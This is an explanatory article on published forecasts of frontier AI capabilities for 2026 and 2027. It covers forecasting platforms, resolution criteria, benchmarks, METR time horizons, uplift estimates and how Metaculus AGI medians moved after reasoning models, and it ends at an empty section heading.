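# Forecasts of frontier AI capabilities in 2026 and 2027: crowd platforms, expert panels, trend projections and scenarios

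## What the forecasts predict and how to read them

A forecast of AI capabilities is a dated claim about what AI systems will be able to do, how much computing power their developers will put into them, or how much money they will earn. Since 2020 a handful of websites, research institutes and authors have published such claims about 2026 and 2027. Outsiders can check them because each has a number, a deadline and usually a named source for the answer. The claims came from volunteers on forecasting sites, panels of specialists, analysts who extended trend lines, and a few authors who wrote scenarios, which are stories of the near future with a date on each development.

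The methods have little in common, but the forecasts rest on the same few measurements and statistical terms, which a newcomer can easily misread.

### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can sign up, assign probabilities to questions about the future and get a score once the answers are known. Manifold, founded in December 2021, is a prediction market that uses play money. Users trade shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. The user who opened the market normally decides how it settles. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs a yearly survey on where AI will stand at the end of the year. AI Futures Project, which published *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, helped write the 2026 edition, which covers benchmark scores, revenues, AI's effect on the speed of work, and public opinion.

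The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the institute recruits and surveys them. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects data on models, computing and benchmarks, and projects the trends forward. The AI Futures Project, a research group, produced the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It also maintains a mathematical model of when AI will automate its own development. Many of these forecasters rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and makes few forecasts itself.

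A question on a forecasting site comes with resolution criteria, the written rules that set what evidence decides it, from which source and by what date. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the text as written and annul a question when something happens that the text doesn't cover.

### Compute, benchmarks and revenue

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4, its 2023 successor, at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. Developers seldom publish this number, so forecasters usually work from outside estimates.

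For several years, growth in this number was the most convenient guide to how good the next model would be. That became less true in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. During training, it attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass a test, and the training strengthens the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. The resulting model may write pages of intermediate steps before it replies. OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Between those dates, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which anyone could download. R1 outscores o1 on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of software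 repair tasks in the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field.

The training compute figure excludes the computing a model uses to produce long answers. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was calling it "increasingly fraught" to think of training compute as a single number that determines capability.

Benchmarks measure capability more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Forecasting questions about these scores are clear but don't stay useful for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Scores typically follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. In the middle of the curve, a slightly better model scores much higher, but near 0% and 100%, models of quite different ability get almost the same score. A forecast of "90% by December" can therefore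 be badly wrong about the score but nearly right about the underlying ability, or the reverse.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to get around saturation. It combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. A model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. If one model has results on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, a statistical fit can use the overlap at B to estimate how hard A is relative to C and place the models on a common scale.

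The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and a gap of ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. One weakness for forecasting is that developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Another is that each new batch of results changes the whole fit, so a model's score may change after its release even if nobody tests it again. Anyone who writes a forecasting question with an ECI threshold therefore has to specify the date on which to read the score.

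Revenue is a cruder guide to capability, but it has no upper limit, and customers tend to stop paying for tools that don't help them. Forecasters generally use annualised revenue, which is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February 2026, nine months after its release. That figure is a rate of earning rather than a total received. When a company is growing fast, a question about its total revenue over a calendar year will have a much lower answer than one about its annualised revenue at the end of that year.

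### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the time skilled people need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For o3, it was about 110 minutes.

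To get that number, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human completion time, and one way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness of the fall. Suppose an invented model has h = 4 hours and k = 1. On a four-hour task the formula gives 50%. On a one-hour task it gives 80%, so one hour is the model's 80% time horizon. On a sixteen-hour task it gives 20%.

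The 80% figure is the natural one to quote for work where failures have serious consequences, and it is always the shorter of the two. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, h and k, and every task influences both numbers. METR (2026) points out that if a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can go down.

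METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not, as people often assume, how long a model can work alone. A model that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chances on each task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are closer to a freelancer on the first day than to an employee who knows the project. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

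### Uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, and 2 means twice the speed. Forecasters care about it because a large enough uplift in AI research would make AI progress self-reinforcing. But doubling the speed of coding would speed up research by much less than a factor of two.

Kwa (2026) uses half as a rough figure for the share of AI research time spent writing code. At that share, a researcher with a 40-hour week spends 20 hours coding. If an AI assistant doubles coding speed, the same work takes 30 hours, 10 for coding and 20 for everything else, so the researcher becomes 1.33 times as fast. An assistant that wrote code instantly could at most double the researcher's pace, because the other 20 hours of work would remain.

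The true gain is probably a little higher, since a researcher for whom code has become cheap will choose projects that use more of it. Kwa, who works at METR, models this with a standard production function from economics, in which uplift equals the growth in code output raised to the power of coding's share of the time. Here that is 2 to the power 0.5, or 1.41. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.)

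Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme case, in which digital workers multiplied the thinking available to a company by 900, and concluded that computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the rule of thumb that the pace of research is proportional to labour speed to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If compute is unchanged, making labour 1.41 times as fast makes research 1.21 times as fast. Redwood Research guesses that research accounts for about two thirds of AI progress, and that larger training runs supply the remaining third and get no faster. Overall AI progress would then be 1.14 times as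 fast (two thirds of 1.21 plus one third).

So doubling coding speed makes overall progress only 14% faster. The exponents are guesses. If the exponent on labour were 0.3 or 0.7, both of which Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible, the gain would be 7% or 18%.

Reported uplifts also differ in what they compare. One approach is to ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This overstates AI's benefit if the work included things nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and Kwa describes colleagues at METR generating plenty of such code. Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster every employee would have to work without any AI for the company to be equally well off. METR (2026) tried to capture the difference by asking people in a survey about the speed of their work and, separately, its value to their team.

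Self-reports are unreliable. Kwa recounts a METR experiment from early 2025 in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The companies have better evidence but release little of it. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

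### Medians, modes and calibration

A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability, while a forecast for a date or an amount is a distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over the possible answers. Metaculus summarises a distribution by its median and its 25th and 75th percentiles (the quartiles). Half the probability lies on either side of the median. A quarter lies below the 25th percentile and a quarter above the 75th, so the forecaster thinks the answer is as likely to fall between the quartiles as outside them. A wider gap between the quartiles means the forecaster is less certain.

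Sites combine individual forecasts into a crowd forecast in different ways. Metaculus's community median is the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. In its example, three users at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community forecast of 60%. AI Digest's survey reports the median of its participants' medians, which doesn't show how unsure each participant was.

The mode is the single most likely value, and for dates it often comes earlier than the median. An event cannot happen before today, but it can be delayed for decades, so the distribution has a long tail on one side only. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026, for the arrival of some AI milestone:

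| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031 | 7% | 72% |
| 2032 | 5% | 77% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 15% | 92% |
| After 2040, or never | 8% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027, which is therefore the mode. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2029, which is the median, and the quartiles fall in 2027 and 2032. This forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still give a 72% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it. *AI 2027* takes its title from a mode of this kind. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that their medians had been somewhat later.

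Some date forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its date forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. For anyone who expects such a slowdown, those dates are too early.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time, which is how Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes its own crowd's forecasts. One resolved question is weak evidence of calibration, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% still fail to happen about three times in ten. It takes a long run of questions to tell that forecaster from a careless one.

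## Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Metaculus has two open questions on when general AI will arrive, and journalists often quote their dates. The one with criteria that are easier to meet is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. On 26 October 2026 the community median for the easier question was 3 September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters. On 5 December the median for the harder question was 29 April 2030, from about 1,900.

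Each of the two dates is a forecast of when a single system will have passed four particular tests, not of when general AI in the everyday sense will arrive. The choice of tests explains much of what is odd about the answers.

### How a question runs

Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators pick the best and edit them. Forecasters don't stake money. For a while after a question opens, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast so that early guesses don't anchor later ones. A forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it, so the median gives recent forecasts more weight.

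The Metaculus community median excludes bots' forecasts by default. This exclusion matters more than it used to. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, including those in the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's tournaments.

Forecasters earn points by a logarithmic rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains. For a yes-or-no question, the "Baseline" score works out as

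score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns zero either way. The point of the logarithm is that nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who thinks an event 80% likely, and enters 80%, gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, which by their own reckoning averages +28. Entering 99% would raise the reward to +99 and the penalty to −564, and the average would drop to −34. A second measure, the "Peer" score, is the average gap between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everybody else's, so it rewards beating the other forecasters.

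For a date question, the scoring formula replaces p with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct date. A forecast with a narrow peak scores well if the peak falls on that date and badly otherwise.

Metaculus averages scores over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and if a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. The weak question opened on 18 January 2020 and is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. If the answer turns out to be 3 September 2027, the question will have run for 7.6 of its 180 years, and a forecaster who was right from the first day will receive about 4% of the full score. Anyone who revises a forecast now is competing for less than 1%. Points therefore give forecasters little reason to keep updating, though curiosity and reputation may.

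Only the site's administrators can settle a question. They can annul a question whose wording proves flawed, or resolve it as "ambiguous" if the facts remain too unclear. Nobody gets a score in either case. They can also clarify the wording of an open question, though they hesitate when a change would hurt people who have already forecast. For a few unusually important questions, Metaculus hands the decision to a "resolution council", a person or group named in the criteria. The answer to a date question is the day on which the criteria were met, even if the administrators resolve it much later.

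### The two lists of tests

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% average on a broad set of exam-style questions |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems, first attempt only |
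| Action | All 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a detailed model car from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with people and programs they can't see and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. The SAT is the American college entrance exam, and the 75th percentile in mathematics was 600 out of 800 in 2016. The system has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls.

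A single "unified" system must do all four. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes working notes online, reproduces the clause, under which the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report in words on its progress through the game. This requirement is meant to rule out a set of specialised programs that merely share an interface.

The general list is harder in almost every respect. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, gives an older version of the text in full. In the adversarial Turing test, judges must ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when equipped with suitable robotic hardware. The knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The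 programming test is APPS, another dataset from Hendrycks' group.

Metaculus has since relaxed the knowledge test requirement. The older text required a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the wording from 26 February 2026, which requires only the average.

The older text also allows the general question to resolve in three ways: someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author. The second route is lenient, because a company could resolve the question without demonstrating its system.

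### What the crowd expects

In June, the Metaculus medians were 23 June 2028 for the question on weakly general AI and February 2033 for the question on general AI. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For general AI, it ran from 26 March 2028 to October 2036, with a median of 8 November 2030. That median has since moved another six months earlier.

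The lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI was already a month in the past when Metaculus displayed it. The crowd was therefore putting a quarter of its probability on dates that had passed, though the question was still open. Some of this could be reasonable, because the answer is the day a system met the criteria, and a forecaster may believe that one did so last summer and that the proof is still to come. Some of it probably comes from people who entered a date long ago and never returned. Readers can't tell from the published numbers how much each group contributes.

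A related question is how many months will pass between weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the first superintelligent AI. In October, the median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027 for weak AGI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the crowd's date at the time for general AI. Taken literally, these medians imply that superintelligence will arrive before a system that can pass for human over two hours and build a model car, but medians from different groups of people don't have to be consistent.

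The Metaculus community's record gives limited reason to trust its forecasts of general AI. According to Metaculus, the community's forecasts scored in the 99.5th percentile of a large forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. They have been less accurate on AI questions. An earlier Metaculus analysis of these questions used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.207 on AI questions, compared with 0.108 on all the site's questions that resolved in 2021. Neither score is strong evidence of how accurate the community will be on a single date question that has been open for almost seven years.

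### Why the weak question is still open

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that three of the four criteria for weak general AI had been met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the Atari game.

The two written tests are the easy part. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes many news reports that summer of AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems, and such systems can easily score 600 on a school mathematics exam. Winograd sentences were hard for earlier programs, which had little grasp of everyday situations, but today's models routinely handle far more tangled text.

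Mollick's claim about the Turing test is easier to dispute. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, reconstructs its rules. In the final, four judges questioned four bots and four people over four rounds. In each round, each judge exchanged instant messages with one bot and one person for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2018 winner, Mitsuku, received bronze and was far from earning silver. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, in a different format without judges, and then ended it.

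Metaculus administrators have said they understand the criterion to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is harder to pass than a short chat with members of the public. A judge who knows how language models fail can find a weakness and keep testing it. The model also has to hide its strengths. Steve Worswick, who built Mitsuku, pointed out that a contestant who gives the exact population of Norway on demand doesn't sound human, whereas "no idea" does. Judges would identify an ordinary commercial model within minutes, so somebody would have to retrain it, or at least instruct it carefully, to seem less capable than it is, and there is little money in doing so.

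Chance is also a problem. If a bot were indistinguishable from a person, each of the four judges would have a 50% chance of being fooled, and the bot would fool at least two of them 69% of the time. Under the old rules, even a perfect imitation would therefore fail 31% of the time, which falls short of the criterion's requirement to win "reliably".

*Montezuma's Revenge* is the clearest gap. The player climbs ladders, avoids skulls and fetches keys, often for long stretches without scoring a point. That made the game a standard hard case for reinforcement learning, which depends on rewards. The 100-hour limit is meant to test whether a system learns quickly, as a person would, and to exclude one that plays millions of games. Few laboratories attempt the game now. If one did, people would argue about the result, because a large language model has probably read walkthroughs and would not be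 learning the game from the screen alone.

The question also requires a single system to meet every criterion, whereas Mollick's list names three systems. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet against because of the game and the single-system requirement. That requirement makes little difference for the written tests, because a new model can generally do what its predecessors did, but it matters for the conversation test and the game. A company would have to train one model to pass as an ordinary human in conversation, have it play a forty-year-old game, and publish the results.

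The weak forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone will make the attempt. A technical advance could settle the question, but so could a well-funded hobbyist working for a month. This is a good reason not to read the 2027 median as an estimate of when AI will become more capable.

### Too weak, or needlessly hard

Some critics think the criteria are too weak. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay on AGI prediction markets, argues that a system could meet Metaculus's criteria for general AI without being a true AGI. It cites OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on graduate-level science questions but was still not independent enough to replace remote workers. The essay's concern is that a set of tests can miss the ability to carry on with a job for weeks. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* similarly worried that a rigid model could pass every item without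 being able to develop new abilities for itself. Traders gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, though the market is tiny and its creator will settle it by personal judgement.

The same essay also makes the opposite case. An AI might do all the purely intellectual work that people do before any robot assembles the Ferrari, and many people would call that AGI. The essay expects robotics to be the limiting item, provided the programming dataset doesn't contain too many errors. (If more than a tenth of its problems had faulty answers, no honest system could reach 90%.)

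Events since then have supported the second complaint. The written items on both lists look dated, leaving imitation of a human, an old game and manual dexterity, none of which is needed to automate office work or AI research. A commenter on *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* made a similar point in 2023, arguing that full automation of AI research was more important to forecast and would soon lead to AI passing the Turing test. The reply was that a fake human doesn't have to be a genius researcher, so the Turing test should be easier. It may be easier, but companies have a strong reason to automate research and almost none to win a discontinued prize.

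Another Metaculus question keeps only the Turing test and defines it more tightly. The conversation must last at least two hours, and the judges and human contestants must all be experts in how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the contestants. This removes most of the doubt about what counts as a pass, but somebody still has to organise the test.

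### Questions with near deadlines

Metaculus also has AI questions that end within months. One is about the highest score reached before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In October, the median forecast among 755 forecasters was 96.5%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 94.4% to 98.3%. The middle half of the forecast on the weak AGI question spanned more than three years.

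The question is specific and will soon be answered, but the answer won't be very informative. Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* records a score of 84.6% by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. In June, Metaculus had the expected top score for the year at 92.7%. The estimate is now 96.5%, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to distinguish a good model from a much better one.

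In late February, the creator of the Manifold market had to explain on two successive days what counted as a "model". The creator allowed general-purpose software around the model but not software built specifically for ARC-AGI. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

Using a leaderboard to resolve a question leaves less room for argument about the result. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) relied on a public table that anyone could check on 31 August 2025. Forecasting closed on 1 August, so nobody could copy the answer on the last day. The median forecast at closing was 24%, from 124 people.

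Metaculus administrators annulled part of another short-term question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which covered four benchmarks up to September 2026. The annulled part concerned the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Forecasters expected top scores of 91% on ARC-AGI-2 and 87.4% on OSWorld Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

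A question on training compute fared no better. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The crowd put the probability at 90%. The administrators annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the executive order that had required companies to report training runs of that size. The forecasters may well have been right that a model would use that much compute, but the question depended on the government's continued interest in finding out. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on another platform, sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. It doesn't require a government finding, but companies often keep their training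 compute secret.

The most useful of these questions for judging AI's effect on its own development may be when an AI will first score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, with a time budget of between 8 and 32 hours. A score of 0 is the starting point that METR supplies, and 1 is the result of a strong reference solution. In June 2026, the median forecast was 16 November 2027, based on only 64 forecasters.

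## How forecasts moved when reasoning models arrived

The Metaculus median date for general AI came decades nearer between 2020 and 2023, before anyone had released a reasoning model. Since the release of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, it has slipped by more than three years and then returned to within a month of where it stood in early 2025. The median date for weakly general AI was 20 months later in October 2026 than in spring 2023, although AI had improved enormously.

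### The two medians since 2020

In early 2020, the first twenty or so people to answer Metaculus's question on weakly general AI expected it in about 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median forecast was 2032 by that August, 2047 by October 2021 and 2036 on 12 April 2022. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, attributed the last change to a few recent research papers.

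The general question started with a more distant median. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the 2020 median as 50 years away. The median was mid-2057 in spring 2022 and October 2031 a year later, almost 26 years sooner.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, at the very end of that drop in the forecast. Readers of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a post Leong wrote that month, discussed a chart on which the forecast date for general AI drifts later through 2021, then reverses sharply around the start of 2022. They disagreed about the cause of the reversal. Their suggestions included Google's language model PaLM, DeepMind's Gato, which could chat and play Atari games, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps.

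Metaculus users had not expected the fall. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 users predicted what date the site's best forecasters would give in July 2022 for the arrival of AGI. Their median was May 2035, with the middle half of the forecast between May 2031 and October 2040. The best forecasters actually gave June 2030.

The table shows both medians up to November 2026. Most of the later figures come from archived Metaculus pages, including *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and two come from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. "About" marks a date estimated from the number of forecasters because the archived page had no date.

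| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | mid-2057 | Leong; The Decoder |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| About 2024, earlier copies | Nov 2027 | Nov 2031 | Metaculus; Metaculus |
| About 2024, later copy | Oct 2027 | Jul 2032 | Metaculus |
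| About December 2024 | Dec 2026 | | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025, after o3 | | Jul 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| About February 2025, after R1 | | Apr 2030 | Metaculus |
| About June 2025 | Feb 2027 | Jul 2033 | Metaculus |
| About August 2025, around GPT-5 | Apr 2027 | | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | | Nov 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 20 March 2026, after new coding agents | Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
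| June 2026 | Jun 2028 | Feb 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2030 | Metaculus |
| November 2026 | | Apr 2030 | Metaculus |

The 2024 copies are dated too loosely to show how o1 affected the forecasts that September. By roughly the end of the year, the weak date had moved about ten months closer, but that move may also include the reaction to o3.

80,000 Hours measures the lengthening during 2025 as 28 months, from July 2031 to November 2033. The archived pages show a larger change earlier in the year, when the general median moved from April 2030 after R1 to July 2033 by about June. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August, so it can't have caused most of the change. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, remembers GPT-5 as a flop in the public imagination, but the general median was almost the same at the end of October as in June.

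The shortening in 2026 was also uneven. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and both models were much better at carrying out long programming jobs alone. The general median moved 15 months closer between January and March, six months further away by June, and then 27 months closer by October. The excitement about coding agents at the start of the year coincided with the smaller of the two shortenings.

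### How dates move when nothing happens

A median date can move later simply because time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and it doesn't happen. That 25% has to go to later dates. If the forecaster has learned nothing else, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance, because that date splits the remaining 75% in half.

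In about July 2025, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had a lower quartile of 28 December 2025, a median of 2 May 2027 and an upper quartile of 9 May 2030. If the lower quartile date passed with nobody having met the criteria, and forecasters learned nothing else, the median should move to the date by which the original forecast gave a 62.5% chance. A smooth curve through the three points puts that date around the middle of 2028. The actual median was April 2028 in March 2026 and June 2028 in June 2026. The move to a later median is therefore roughly what one would expect from a crowd that had learned only that nobody had met the criteria, and it doesn't require anyone to have lost confidence in AI.

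The two medians also moved in opposite directions between late October 2025 and March 2026, with the general date moving ten months earlier and the weak date six months later. If both questions tracked capability, their medians should have moved in the same direction.

By the same arithmetic, although the general median has barely moved since early 2025, forecasters have apparently seen enough progress to bring the date two or three years nearer than it would otherwise have been. In about February 2025, the median was April 2030, the upper quartile was April 2038, and a quarter of the probability lay before 10 October 2026. The passing of time alone should have pushed the median to about early 2033. Instead it was November 2030 in October and April 2030 a few weeks later. These sums are rough because they assume that people revise their forecasts, and many don't.

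### Before and after o3

The AI Digest survey for 2025 comes closest to an experiment on how a new model changes forecasts, because OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Futures Project counts 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who did so after it.

The difference was largest, or at least best documented, for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Participants predicted the best score by the end of 2025. The record before o3 was 2%, and OpenAI reported about 24% for o3. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) points out that o3's score already exceeded the early group's median forecast for the end of 2025, which was still a year away.

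Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the early group's median forecast about 30% below the eventual score of 40.7% and the late group's about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because otherwise o3 would not have beaten the early median, so the two medians were roughly 11% and 51%. The median forecast rose by about 40 points as the record rose by 22.

But the late group also saw different numbers on the survey page. The survey's organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the launch, from 2% to 24% for FrontierMath and from 55% to about 72% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. People often forecast by adding growth to the figure they are shown, so a higher starting figure would have raised forecasts even among participants who hadn't followed the news. The new SWE-bench figure was also an unfair starting point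 because it came from giving o3 five attempts at each task, as Binksmith and colleagues explain, while the survey counted only single-attempt results.

Respondents also weren't randomly assigned to answer early or late. Several well-known forecasters and researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, shared their own forecasts, which Binksmith and colleagues think may have led some of their followers to take the survey. The late group could therefore have contained more people who already expected fast progress.

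The late group had better information, though, and took more than its share of the top places. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 16th of 413 participants and 14th among those who forecast after o3, so only two of the top 16 had forecast before the announcement, compared with about five if the top 16 had matched the sizes of the groups. The late group as a whole still read too much into o3's mathematics score, and Epoch AI's reviewer admits making the same mistake.

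### New forecasters and copied forecasts

A Metaculus median can move when new forecasters join, even if no one changes their mind. In the month before Leong's 2022 post, the number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 284 to 354. Recent forecasts carry more weight, so 70 newcomers who predicted early dates could have made the median earlier on their own. One commenter on the post couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought about the research papers or were panicking and following the crowd.

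Newcomers are a weaker explanation for the latest fall. Between March and October 2026, the number of people forecasting on the general question rose only from about 1,800 to 1,900, while the median moved 21 months closer. But an active minority of existing users could have produced most of that change.

Following the same people over time avoids the problem of a changing crowd. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* collects dated forecasts from individuals who had made at least two. Most of those who changed their forecasts during 2025 moved to later dates, including Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several members of the AI Futures Project. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The comparison is rough because the forecasters define AGI differently, some changed their definitions, and the chart rounds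 their forecasts to four dates.

Those individuals read one another, and Metaculus users read them. In November 2026, the "key factors" that Metaculus lists beside the general question included an AI Futures Project post from that month, whose title announces an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", and the entry "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself".

Copying a better-informed person can improve a forecast, but it also means that 1,900 forecasts contain much less information than 1,900 independent ones would. If many users change their forecasts because one respected group changed its own, a reader who counts both the group's forecast and the Metaculus median counts some of the same evidence twice. The list of factors doesn't show how often users copy, since a user may cite a post for its arguments or simply adopt its date.

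### Evidence and mood

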